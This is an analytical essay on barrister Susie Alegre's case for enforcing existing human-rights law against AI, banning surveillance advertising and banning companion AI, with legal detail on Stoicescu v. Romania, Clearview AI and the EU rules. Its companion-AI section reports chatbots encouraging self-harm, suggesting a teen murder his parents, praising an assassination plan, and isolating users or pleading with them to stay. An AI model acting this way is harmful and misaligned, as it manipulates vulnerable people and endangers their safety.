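# Susie Alegre on AI regulation: enforcing human-rights law, banning some uses, and the EU AI Act

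## Why Alegre says the law already covers AI

Susie Alegre is an international human-rights barrister and author from the Isle of Man, and a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. She argues that human-rights law already applies to artificial intelligence and that governments mostly need to enforce it. She would also ban a few uses, including surveillance advertising (advertising that tracks people's behaviour and infers their traits, moods or beliefs) and companion AI (chatbots sold as friends, partners or therapists). Her book *Freedom to Think* (2022) grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy collected personal data to predict and influence how people voted. In a December 2024 interview for the Pondering AI podcast episode *Righting AI with Susie Alegre*, she traced her next book, *Human Rights,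 Robot Wrongs* (2024), to the arrival of ChatGPT and the suicide of a young Belgian man after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot.

### The rights she relies on

Alegre starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. It lists civil and political rights, such as life, liberty and privacy, alongside economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and health. Alegre admits that people can rarely sue on the Declaration itself. Its practical force comes from the binding treaties and national laws that governments later based on it. The treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). The national laws include the UK's Human Rights Act 1998, which covers the core civil and political rights but leaves out much of the rest of the Declaration.

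Most of these rights have limits. A government may restrict privacy or free expression for a good enough public reason, provided the restriction is proportionate. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, meaning that no public interest can justify infringing them. Freedom of thought, in article 18 of both the Declaration and the ICCPR, is also absolute. Alegre (2022), in *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, cites a 1993 statement by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the ICCPR, that the article allows no limits on freedom of thought.

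CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), which Alegre wrote with Aaron Shull, the think tank's managing director, divides the right into three parts:

- the right to keep one's thoughts private
- the right to keep them free from manipulation
- the right not to suffer a penalty for thoughts alone

All three concern a person's inner life. Once someone voices an opinion, the law may impose consequences for it. Alegre adds that an attempt to manipulate someone can violate the right even if it fails. On that view, a company that sells voter manipulation cannot defend itself by showing that its product does not work.

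### Existing law, and who can use it

In The Evolving Leader's podcast interview *Being Human in the Age of AI with Susie Alegre*, Alegre said that contract law, copyright, liability rules and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) already apply to AI companies. She added that British judges interpret whatever law is before them in light of the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act whenever a case touches on rights or equality. Exceptionalism is her term for the view, common in and around the technology industry, that AI is new territory that slow-moving law has yet to reach.

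In *Technology-Facilitated Mind Hacking*, the Canadian law professor Emily Laidlaw (2024) explains that a UK court is itself a public authority under the Human Rights Act, so it must apply the law compatibly with human rights even when both parties are private. The claimant still needs an ordinary legal claim, such as breach of confidence, which the model Naomi Campbell relied on when she sued a newspaper publisher. Similarly, the family of someone harmed by a chatbot might sue for negligence and ask the judge to take account of the right to life. Claims against public bodies are more direct. A school or immigration department that uses AI to make decisions must respect the Human Rights Act, and a court can review those decisions.

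Human-rights law is harder to apply to companies because human-rights treaties bind states. Alegre responds with the doctrine of positive obligations, which requires a state to protect people's rights against private parties as well as not violate them itself. A government that leaves its citizens without protection against a company may break human-rights law even though the company did the harm.

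In Alegre's account, people mostly lack access to justice, the practical ability to bring a claim and get a remedy. Hardly anyone can afford to sue a rich technology company, least of all across several jurisdictions. Regulators can act on people's behalf, but they are slow and need money, which is why the budget of the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission matters to her. She does not expect AI to fill the gap with cheap legal advice. She told The Evolving Leader that a chatbot's advice may look credible but be nonsense, and she feared a worse two-tier system in which the rich keep their lawyers and everyone else makes do with software. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens her complaint about nonsense more than her fear of a two-tier system.

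### The stray dogs of Bucharest

Alegre's favourite illustration of a positive obligation is a pack of stray dogs in Romania. The state had to answer for the damage the dogs did. In *Siri, Tell Us About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*, a 2024 episode of CIGI's Policy Prompt podcast, she compared technology companies to the dogs.

In October 2000 about seven strays attacked Georgeta Stoicescu, a 71-year-old pensioner, outside her home in Bucharest. She injured her head and broke her thigh bone, and by 2003 she could not move about at all. The city then had some 200,000 stray dogs, and roughly 22,000 people had needed medical care after attacks in 2000 alone. Mrs Stoicescu and her husband took the matter to Strasbourg in January 2001; when she died in 2007, he carried the case on. (Alegre, telling the story from memory, has the family bring it after her death.)

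In *Georgel and Georgeta Stoicescu v. Romania* (2011), the Romanian government argued that it could not answer for every accident and that society shared the blame for the stray dogs. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that others shared the blame but still ruled against Romania. It relied on article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, which includes a person's physical and psychological integrity. When a danger to the public is grave enough, the authorities must act in good time and consistently. They do not have to succeed, and courts must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Romania lost because its officials had detailed information about the attacks and regulations for controlling strays, but could name no concrete step they had taken at the time to enforce those regulations. They had also given the victim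 no redress. The judges relied on figures for the whole city, without asking whether anyone had reason to think that Mrs Stoicescu in particular was in danger.

Alegre says no government can now claim to be unaware of the risks that AI poses to human rights. That addresses the knowledge part of the test, which is the easier part. Nobody in the Bucharest case disputed what the dogs had done, but Alegre grants that a chatbot's role in a suicide is open to argument. The Strasbourg judges also leave governments wide discretion over priorities, and Judge Luis López Guerra thought the majority had left too little. In his dissent, which appears on the legal database Lexploria, he pointed out that public authorities must provide clean water, health care, road safety and much else from limited means. He did not think the Court had the power to decide that dogs came first. A government accused of neglecting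 AI would make much the same argument, and it would be more persuasive if the government had taken at least some action.

The other half of the judgment, which Alegre did not mention in the interview, suits her argument about access to justice even better. Before winning in Strasbourg, Mrs Stoicescu had sued in Bucharest for about €4,000. The court asked for a €250 fee, but she and her husband lived on €80 a month. She borrowed enough to pay €20, and the court threw the claim out. A higher court then awarded her about €400, but the Bucharest Court of Appeal cancelled the award because she should have sued the municipal council, not the mayor's office. She then sued the council and learned that the city had meanwhile transferred responsibility for stray dogs to the district mayors. The Strasbourg judges ruled unanimously that Romania had denied her effective access to a court, according to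 the court's press release, *Romanian authorities failed to protect 71-year-old woman who was left disabled* (2011). Mediafax's *ECHR* (2011) reported that her widower received €9,000, nearly eleven years after the attack.

### Why she calls a global AI treaty "obfuscation"

On Pondering AI, Alegre used the word "obfuscation" for the argument that the world needs an international convention or agency to manage AI. She sees it as a diversion because it implies that no law applies now, which suits anyone who wants to carry on regardless. Waiting for global agreement also delays things that a national parliament could do quickly. She doubts that governments would respect or enforce a new treaty when international institutions are under more strain than at any time in 75 years. She is especially wary of a global body run by the people who build and sell AI.

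She was more favourable to treaties in 2022. In a policy brief that year, she suggested a UN convention on freedom of thought, along with a special envoy and possibly an expert body to oversee new technology. The two positions are partly compatible, because the convention would create no new right. It would spell out what states must do about an existing one, as the conventions on slavery and torture do. But her doubt about whether governments would honour a new agreement also applies to this convention.

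Her argument also works best against people who want a treaty because they think no law covers AI. Others want one because companies can move to the laxest country, or because no government will restrain its own developers while its rivals press ahead. They can accept everything she says about existing law without changing their minds. She replies on Policy Prompt that a country achieves something worthwhile by protecting the people inside its own borders, whatever its neighbours do. That is true of a deceptive chatbot sold in Britain, but less obviously true of dangers that originate abroad.

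Alegre acknowledges that existing law has gaps. Her clearest example is the sexual deepfake, an intimate image of someone faked with AI without their consent. Criminal law in some places may be unclear about these images or may not cover them at all, and there she wants legislators to create a specific offence. She sees short, targeted laws like this, including bans, as a quick way to settle what the law is.

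### Clearview AI and the regulators

To show that existing law can be enforced against AI companies, Alegre told The Evolving Leader that data-protection authorities such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had found that some were acting unlawfully and had fined them heavily or told them to stop. She did not name the companies. The ICO's action against Clearview AI fits her description and has gone on long enough to test her claim.

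Clearview is an American company that collects pictures of faces from the public internet, maps the faces and lets its clients search the results, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025) explains. The database reportedly holds more than 60 billion images. On 23 May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview more than £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it held. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies, whose work falls outside the UK GDPR, Britain's general data-protection regulation.

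The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. The judges held that the exemption protects activities reserved to states, and Clearview is a private business. Monitoring people's behaviour brings a foreign company within reach of the regulation, and the judges took a broad view of what counts as monitoring. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says they drew a comparison with a CCTV camera, which monitors from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone looks at the footage. Clearview's software gathers pictures of the same person from different times and places, some showing them drinking, smoking or watching sport, and the judges saw this as monitoring too. The regulator won on three of its four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

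The Upper Tribunal sent the substance of the appeal back to the First-tier Tribunal, according to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Clearview then obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19–21 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The company denies that it monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could put it out of business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. No judgment had appeared by early December. Four and a half years after the fine, no tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview broke the law, and even if the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to decide that question.

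On the Upper Tribunal's reading, a general data-protection law reaches a face-search engine run from another continent, as Alegre would predict. Her diagnosis of what is missing fits less well, because the ICO has had lawyers and has persisted. Since 2022 it has been arguing about what the law covers, at first before a tribunal that disagreed with it. A statute that named the practice might have spared it some of that argument. Private claimants have done no better in the United States, where a federal appeals court cancelled a class settlement with Clearview whose benefits it called "meager", as Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports.

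Alegre has also praised the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for using consumer law against technology companies, and the agency has since turned to the leading AI developers. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, in a probe it began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC needed no AI statute for this because it is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which Axios noted the same month in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation is still far from a ruling that the companies broke the law.

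### Canada, and a right the courts have hardly touched

How much existing law can do depends heavily on the country. Laidlaw's brief for the CIGI project on freedom of thought, which Alegre and Shull lead, gives a bleak account of Canada. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of thought but binds only government, so TikTok owes its Canadian users no constitutional duty. The British route through ordinary lawsuits is also much narrower in Canada, because the Charter does not bind the courts. Canadian judges may develop judge-made law in line with "Charter values", a little at a time. They may use those values to interpret most statutes only if the wording is ambiguous, and statutes govern most of what technology companies do. Where no law exists, a court cannot order Parliament to legislate. The right itself is also weaker on paper, because the Charter allows reasonable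 limits on every right it contains, so none is absolute.

Laidlaw agrees with Alegre about international law. Canada has been a party to the ICCPR since 1976, and the Covenant requires states to protect people's rights against private interference, so Canadian law arguably falls short of the country's treaty obligations. Laidlaw proposes new or amended legislation on privacy, AI and online safety. For Canadians, enforcing existing law therefore means getting legislators to pass laws that a treaty already requires, which no regulator or court can do. Alegre acknowledges that the enforceability of rights depends on where you are and, in some cases, who you are.

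Another difficulty, in every country, is that courts have hardly interpreted freedom of thought, as Alegre and Shull concede. They can point to little more than a European ruling that "thought" is a comprehensive concept and a 2019 Spanish Constitutional Court decision that treated the right as relevant when political parties profile voters. The lack of precedent is a bigger problem for an absolute right than for an ordinary one. A judge who finds that a company has invaded someone's privacy can still weigh the company's reasons. Freedom of thought allows no such weighing, so the outcome depends entirely on whether the right covers the conduct, and above all on what counts as manipulation. A cautious judge will prefer to decide on other grounds. The ICO's case against Clearview rests on data protection and the FTC's probe on consumer law, so neither needs freedom of thought.

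Alegre and Shull want the Human Rights Committee to settle the question with a General Comment, its authoritative statement of what a right in the ICCPR means. The present one on article 18 dates from 1993. A new one would give examples of technology that violates the right and list the factors for judging doubtful cases. They think waiting for national and regional courts to draw the line case by case would take too long. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, recommended the same in 2021. Unlike a treaty, a General Comment needs no government's signature, but it does not bind national courts. A British judge could take it into account if someone managed to bring a case, but a Canadian TikTok user would still have no constitutional claim against the company.

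## A ban on surveillance advertising

Alegre had worked on privacy and data protection for years without, by her own account, really feeling why they mattered. That changed early in 2017, when she read an article about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed it could infer people's personalities from their online data and use the results to change what they did on polling day. In Response-ability.tech's *An interview with Susie Alegre* (2022), she explained that such a campaign could work by keeping a few Remainers at home and getting a few Leavers out to vote, without turning any Remainers into Leavers. Her own Facebook feed before the Brexit referendum had been full of friends who agreed with her, and she wondered whether someone had encouraged her complacency, though she accepts that she will never know.

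Alegre's question was whether the law should let anyone sell voter manipulation, effective or not. Her first article on the subject, *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica's methods had sceptics from the start. In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office concluded that the company had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. On a Carnegie Council podcast in 2023 Alegre agreed that Barack Obama's campaign had used microtargeting first, and said that if a technique interferes with freedom of thought, "it has to be banned", whichever side uses it.

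### From tracking to targeting

Companies use much the same technique to sell shoes. Websites and apps record what people read and buy, where they go and how long they linger on a post. Software combines these records into a profile and infers things the person never disclosed, such as a personality type or a bad mood. When the person opens a page, an automated auction sells the space on it to an advertiser. *Expert workshop on surveillance business model* (2021), a concept note from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), explains that the process takes milliseconds. Intermediaries' software, rather than the website's owner or the advertiser, picks who sees which advert.

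On a podcast made by Freedom, a company whose app blocks distracting websites, Alegre said the information offered in these auctions might include whether someone has a gambling problem or suffers from anxiety.

The steps in surveillance advertising engage different parts of freedom of thought. Tracking by itself is mostly a matter of privacy, since a record that someone bought fennel reveals no thoughts. Drawing inferences about people from such records engages the right to keep one's thoughts private. For example, Alegre came across British research suggesting that people who buy fresh fennel are trustworthy. Choosing an advert to exploit those inferences engages the right to be free from manipulation.

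The right not to be penalised for one's thoughts is at stake when someone reuses an advertising profile for another purpose. In 2016 a British car insurer wanted to set young drivers' premiums by analysing the personality traits in their Facebook posts, and overusing exclamation marks would have counted against them. Facebook refused to allow it, but Alegre worries that another company will agree. An inference can hurt someone even when it is wrong, and she usually compares this to witch trials, where innocence did little to protect people once a witchfinder had inferred guilt from signs such as a cat or a wart.

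### What she wants to ban

In 2017, before she called for a ban, Alegre said that any technology designed to manipulate how people think or feel was arguably impermissible, but for social networks she asked only that users be able to opt in or out of the algorithms that interpret their activity. Her 2021 policy brief, *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, stressed that states have a positive obligation to protect people's thoughts from businesses. She told Freedom that abolishing surveillance advertising had at first seemed "pie in the sky".

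By spring 2022, when *Freedom to Think* came out, Alegre was calling for a ban on surveillance advertising. Asked for one wish on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, she said she would "start by banning surveillance advertising". She does not think such advertising is the whole problem, but it pays for much of the technology that tries to read people's minds, and a ban would remove the profit.

Alegre gave her clearest definition in her May 2022 interview with Response-ability.tech, where she said that advertising that relies on analysing a person's inner life to manipulate them "should never be allowed". She has no objection to contextual advertising, such as an advert for a tent on a camping website. Her example of what she wants to stop is a company deciding that three in the morning, when someone is scrolling through a miserable Facebook feed, is a good time to offer them online gambling.

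A lot of advertising tracks people but hardly analyses their inner lives, such as adverts that follow you around the internet with the shoes you looked at yesterday. A ban using Alegre's May 2022 definition might not cover these adverts. On the Freedom podcast, however, she defined surveillance advertising by the auction system itself, which would include them. The OSCE note is broader still and covers digital advertising targeted at individuals, usually through tracking and profiling; it cites the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Time to Ban Surveillance-Based Advertising* (2021). Alegre's argument from freedom of thought best supports the narrow ban. The broad ban needs support from privacy law, or from the practical point that nobody outside the auction can tell whether an advert used someone's mood or only their shoe size.

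Alegre also opposes limiting the ban to children. In 2022 President Biden and the French digital minister, Cédric O, both talked about ending surveillance advertising to young people. She replied that a ban for children alone would be hard to carry out, and that if the practice violates a child's rights, it violates everyone's.

### Why consent does not rescue it

Alegre rejects the industry's usual defence that users agreed. In 2017 she gave the familiar answer that nobody reads the terms and conditions, which are long and hard to follow, and that companies keep finding new uses for the data anyway. A better consent form might fix that, but her later argument applies whatever the form says. In a passage of *Freedom to Think* quoted in the CIGI report she wrote with Shull, she says, "We cannot sell our absolute rights." She thinks an agreement to give up freedom of thought is void however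 carefully the person read it, just as a contract to become a slave is.

Alegre and Shull accept that consent sometimes matters. If you ask an app to nag you into taking a walk, your free and informed agreement may mean that it does not interfere with your thoughts at all. But they hold that consent no longer counts once a practice clearly crosses the line in all or most circumstances. Their case therefore depends on their earlier argument that surveillance advertising crosses that line. Someone who thinks it is merely annoying will see no reason to stop an adult from accepting it in exchange for a free service, and the comparison with slavery will not persuade them.

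In January 2023 European regulators rejected Meta's claim that its contract with Facebook and Instagram users entitled it to use their data for personalised adverts. Alegre told the Carnegie Council podcast that the business model had been found unlawful, but the ruling was narrower and left Meta free to look for another legal basis. In November 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a choice between accepting the adverts and paying a subscription, which Gilbert (2024), in *Good Surveillance?*, puts at €120 to €156 a year. Alegre and Shull say that consent given under pressure, or in return for a high price, is not really consent, and a yearly fee for refusing looks like a form of pressure.

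### Testing one advert

To separate influence from manipulation, Ahmed Shaheed, the UN rapporteur, proposed four criteria in 2021, and Alegre and Shull commented on each:

- **Consent.** Did the person agree, freely and with enough information, and were they capable of agreeing? Alegre and Shull consider this the hardest of the four.
- **Concealment.** Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence? They treat secrecy as evidence of intent, which does not decide the matter.
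- **Unequal power.** Is one side much stronger, and does it use its strength to shut out other views? Online, they say, the imbalance is mainly one of information.
- **Harm.** Shaheed notes that some experts require harm and others see it as an aggravating factor. For Alegre and Shull, being manipulated is itself a harm.

They then suggest eight further factors for the Human Rights Committee to consider:

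- the scope and scale of the practice
- whether the public, or the people concerned, know about the tactic
- whether they can understand its effect
- whether its design bypasses rational thought
- how intense the exposure is and how long it lasts
- whether it targets biases or vulnerabilities, especially ones learned from data
- any imbalance of power
- whether people can, in practice, say no

Suppose a 15-year-old is on a social network late at night. The software detects that she lingers on sad posts, infers that she is feeling low and shows her an advert for a slimming product. She accepted the terms when she joined, but probably did not understand them. She does not know that the company knows so much about her mood. The product could plausibly make her feel worse.

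Concealment is less straightforward, because the advert is labelled and she can see that somebody wants to sell her something. She cannot see from the label that the company chose this moment because she was unhappy. A lawyer for the company would argue that a label satisfies Shaheed's test. That defence is harder under the added factors, which include whether she knows about the tactic and understands its effect. They also include the use of a vulnerability found in her data, which is the worst feature of the case, and her practical ability to refuse, which is small if all her friends use the network. Two factors depend on the facts. One advert is very different from six months of them, and a girl in a low mood may be easier to persuade but can still read an advert and ignore it.

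Most of the answers suggest manipulation, and she has further support because she is a child. Alegre noted in 2022 that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child encourages states to prohibit practices, such as emotional analytics, that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought.

Small changes to the example make the case for a ban less clear. If the same software shows the girl a crisis helpline, the harm disappears and the advert probably helps her, but the company has still inferred her mood without asking. If that inference violates an absolute right, the good purpose cannot excuse it, and a strict ban would remove the helpline along with the slimming product. Alternatively, the slimming company could track nobody and buy space on a web page about teenage depression. Alegre would allow this contextual advertising, although it reaches the same girl in the same mood.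 The twelve criteria would catch some of these problems, but they have no weights or pass mark, so two careful judges could disagree.

According to the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights, Alegre wrote a legal opinion for a complaint that the campaign group Privacy International made to the French data-protection authority in 2020. The complaint was about mental-health websites that shared data for targeted advertising.

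### The case against a ban

One objection to a ban is that the adverts do not work well enough to threaten anyone's freedom. Alegre told the Data Diva podcast that Facebook could make people miserable by the end of the day by adjusting their news feeds, as it had shown in an experiment. The experiment, published in 2014, found a real but tiny effect. People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. Alegre thinks the attempt is enough, whether or not the adverts work, and she points out that Europe banned subliminal advertising without waiting for proof. She also says that even useless adverts fund profiles that may turn up later in a mortgage application, though this is a good reason to stop lenders from using the profiles and a weaker one for banning the adverts.

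In the interview where she defined the ban, she also conceded that many of the practices in *Freedom to Think* would not necessarily violate the right in a strict legal sense. She meant the book to show where technology was heading. She does think surveillance advertising itself violates the right, but she introduces the consequence with "if I'm right in that", and no court has yet ruled that she is.

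Sam Gilbert, writing for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, opposes a ban on economic grounds. He argues that advertising on Meta's platforms in effect redistributes tens of billions of dollars a year to users in the Global South, who get the same free service as everyone else. If the EU or the United States banned surveillance advertising, he expects Meta would charge for access, because its shareholders would not accept the lower income from contextual adverts. Meta would need $43.60 a year from each user to match its 2021 revenue, and he calculates that this price would be 32 times as great a burden for a typical user in India as for one in the United States. Lower prices in poorer countries would not solve the problem. Netflix charges $37 a year in Pakistan and $243 in Switzerland, but its customers are still mostly well off.

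Gilbert's forecast depends on Meta choosing subscriptions, and it might not. Supporters of a ban in the US Congress cite research that targeted adverts are only about 4% more effective than contextual ones. If so, Meta would have little revenue to replace. That figure seems more plausible for a camping website than for a Facebook feed, which has no single subject to match adverts to.

On principle, Alegre would reply that nobody may trade an absolute right for a cheaper service, and that people in India hold the right as much as people in Britain do. Gilbert partly accepts this. He says that if the adverts do infringe freedom, users in the Global South would gain more from restrictions because they are more numerous. But he does not think the adverts seriously compromise freedom, and admits that he is in the minority. Alegre's argument assumes that they do, so it gives him no reason to change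 his mind. It does show that the subsidy is no defence if she is right. If she is wrong, and surveillance advertising is an ordinary privacy problem, his figures should be considered and count against an outright ban.

### What EU law restricts already

The EU has already banned some surveillance advertising. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are under 18. It also bars them from targeting anyone with profiles built on sensitive data such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The slimming advert is therefore already illegal in the EU if the network knows the girl's age. The gambler at three in the morning has less protection because a bad mood is not on the list of sensitive data, although an inference that someone is depressed may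 well count as health data. The rules apply only to platforms, so they do not cover an ordinary news site that sells its advertising space by auction.

Political advertising in the EU has had stricter rules since October 2025. Campaigns may target people online only with data collected from those people, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political adverts. Profiling with sensitive data is illegal, and so is targeting anyone more than a year below voting age. Cambridge Analytica's method would break most of these rules. The law still allows targeting with consent, which Alegre would not, but Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political adverts in the EU.

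It has also become harder for platforms to get users' consent to surveillance advertising by charging for the alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because the choice it gave users between adverts and a paid subscription broke the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, with nearly twenty new obligations for companies that deal with consumers online, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it would prohibit manipulative design and tackle addictive features and personalised pricing. She welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users.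 Dachwitz (2026) is more critical in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), complaining that Europeans will remain unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data. If he is right, the proposal does not address the practices that Alegre most wants to end. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take their positions before it can become law.

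## A ban on companion AI and other outright prohibitions

In *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024), Alegre proposed that governments ban the sale of AI designed to replace human emotional relationships, with heavy penalties for companies whose technology or advertising appeared to get around the ban. She published it on 10 December 2024, the day after a lawsuit in Texas accused Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, of harming children. A boy at a recent event had asked her why we don't just ban AI girlfriends, and she thought it was a good question.

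She was less definite on Pondering AI the same month, where she said legislators could outlaw the sale of companion AI altogether, or only to under-18s. Either law might simply "put the brakes on" while a country decides what it wants. The under-18 version departs from her earlier position on surveillance advertising, when she opposed limiting a ban to children. It also would not have covered two of the four people whose stories she tells, because they were adults.

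Many companion apps are free, so a ban on "sale" would have to cover those too. In The Breaker's interview *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, Alegre predicted that companies will start charging once people's friendships depend on their software.

### Four cases

The Belgian man known as "Pierre", whose suicide in early 2023 helped prompt *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*, was a married father of two. He had confided in a chatbot about his acute anxiety over climate change, and some of its messages presented it as a rival to his wife. His widow, who knew him best, believes he would still be alive without it. The messages are disturbing, but nobody can tell from them what he would have done without the chatbot, and he was already distressed when he turned to it.

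Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a deep attachment to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia alleged the relationship had made him withdraw from his family and the platform had not responded adequately when he spoke of harming himself. Chat records can show how the platform responded, but they are less helpful in showing whether the relationship caused his withdrawal, because a boy may turn to a chatbot when he is already withdrawing.

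The Texas suit concerned a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). If the allegation is accurate, the company was selling a dangerous product to teenagers, regardless of how the messages affected him.

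The Windsor Castle case provides the least evidence that a chatbot caused someone's actions. Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the castle grounds with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his AI girlfriend on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied admiringly. A judge sentenced him to nine years on 5 October 2023, not in September as Alegre's article says. Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. Before he started using the chatbot, he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, hoping to get close to the royal family, so the chatbot encouraged a plan he already had. Alegre argues more modestly that a real girlfriend might have talked him out of it or called the police, and might have been prosecuted if she had egged him on. On Policy Prompt, she said the chatbot's contribution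 was "debatable" in both this case and Pierre's.

These stories don't show how often companion AI does harm. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Among that many people, some will take their own lives whatever the chatbot tells them, and others may be better off for having talked to it. *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief by the law professor Gaia Bernstein, cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Like Pierre's widow, those students could only give their own judgment of what would have happened without the chatbot.

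### Where the lawsuits stand

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Before a jury heard the case, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. Similar suits against OpenAI were continuing at the time.

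Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports. The chatbots will probably remain available, because a buyer has bid more than $32 million for the platform and will keep it running, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s, and a Delaware court is due to consider it on 7 and 8 December.

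### Coercive control

Alegre compares companion AI to coercive control, a pattern of behaviour in which someone isolates and dominates a partner or relative, which has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. A chatbot told Sewell Setzer to stay loyal to it and ignore other women. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that he did not love his wife. Alegre thinks such messages separate people from those who might help them, and that the company behind the chatbot profits from the resulting dependence.

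Bernstein cites Harvard Business School research on how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. One chatbot replied with a plea for the user to stay because it existed only for them. This research is better evidence than the Bing episode, because Microsoft marketed Bing as a search engine and had no obvious wish for it to pursue journalists romantically.

The English offence of coercive control does not fit companion chatbots well. It applies when the offender and victim are personally connected, through an intimate or family relationship, and the offender knows or ought to know that the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim. A chatbot cannot be a defendant, and the company that owns it is not the user's partner. Alegre says only that the behaviour resembles coercive control, which is a reason to write a new law.

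### Why she distrusts guardrails

Most proposals for making companion AI safer involve guardrails, such as blocking certain topics or showing a crisis helpline when someone mentions suicide. Alegre told The Breaker that the idea was "a false flag". In her view, anything that purports to replace human interaction is already manipulative, whatever it says, because its makers designed it to make people feel they are talking to someone real. A helpline message may interrupt the worst conversation, but it doesn't change the user's relationship with the product.

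People who download Replika know it is software, but Alegre argued on Pondering AI that knowing this does not protect them, because something that responds like a person, never judges and is always available soon becomes persuasive. That is plausible, though people also weep over characters in novels, and nobody calls novelists manipulators for that. Alegre's better argument does not apply to novels. She says a companion app infers what users think and feel from what they confide, then uses that knowledge to draw them further in. This is close to her case against surveillance advertising, and it is much weaker against a companion that does not try to keep its users.

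### The subliminal-advertising precedent

When people ask for more evidence before a ban, Alegre again points to subliminal advertising, and the history supports her. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had sold more popcorn and Coca-Cola in a cinema by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later called the experiment a gimmick. The European Community still banned subliminal techniques in television advertising in 1989.

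The precedent is less helpful for deciding whether to ban something people want. Nobody missed subliminal advertising, so viewers lost nothing from the ban even if the technique was harmless. Millions of people have chosen to download companion apps, and some are very attached to them.

### How a ban fits with existing law

Alegre mostly wants governments to enforce existing law, and she thinks European data-protection law and the EU AI Act may already make some companion AI unlawful. But establishing how those laws apply could take long and costly litigation, whereas a narrow ban would settle the question at once. The Character.AI cases, for example, ended after more than a year of litigation in private settlements that set no precedent on liability.

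A ban would also change what has to be proved. Garcia argued for strict liability, which makes a company answer for a dangerous product even if it was not negligent, but she would still have had to show that the product caused her son's death. Under a ban, a prosecutor would need to show only that the company sold a prohibited product, and not that the product caused the harm, which all four of Alegre's cases leave open. Legislators would still have to be confident that the product does enough harm in general to justify a ban.

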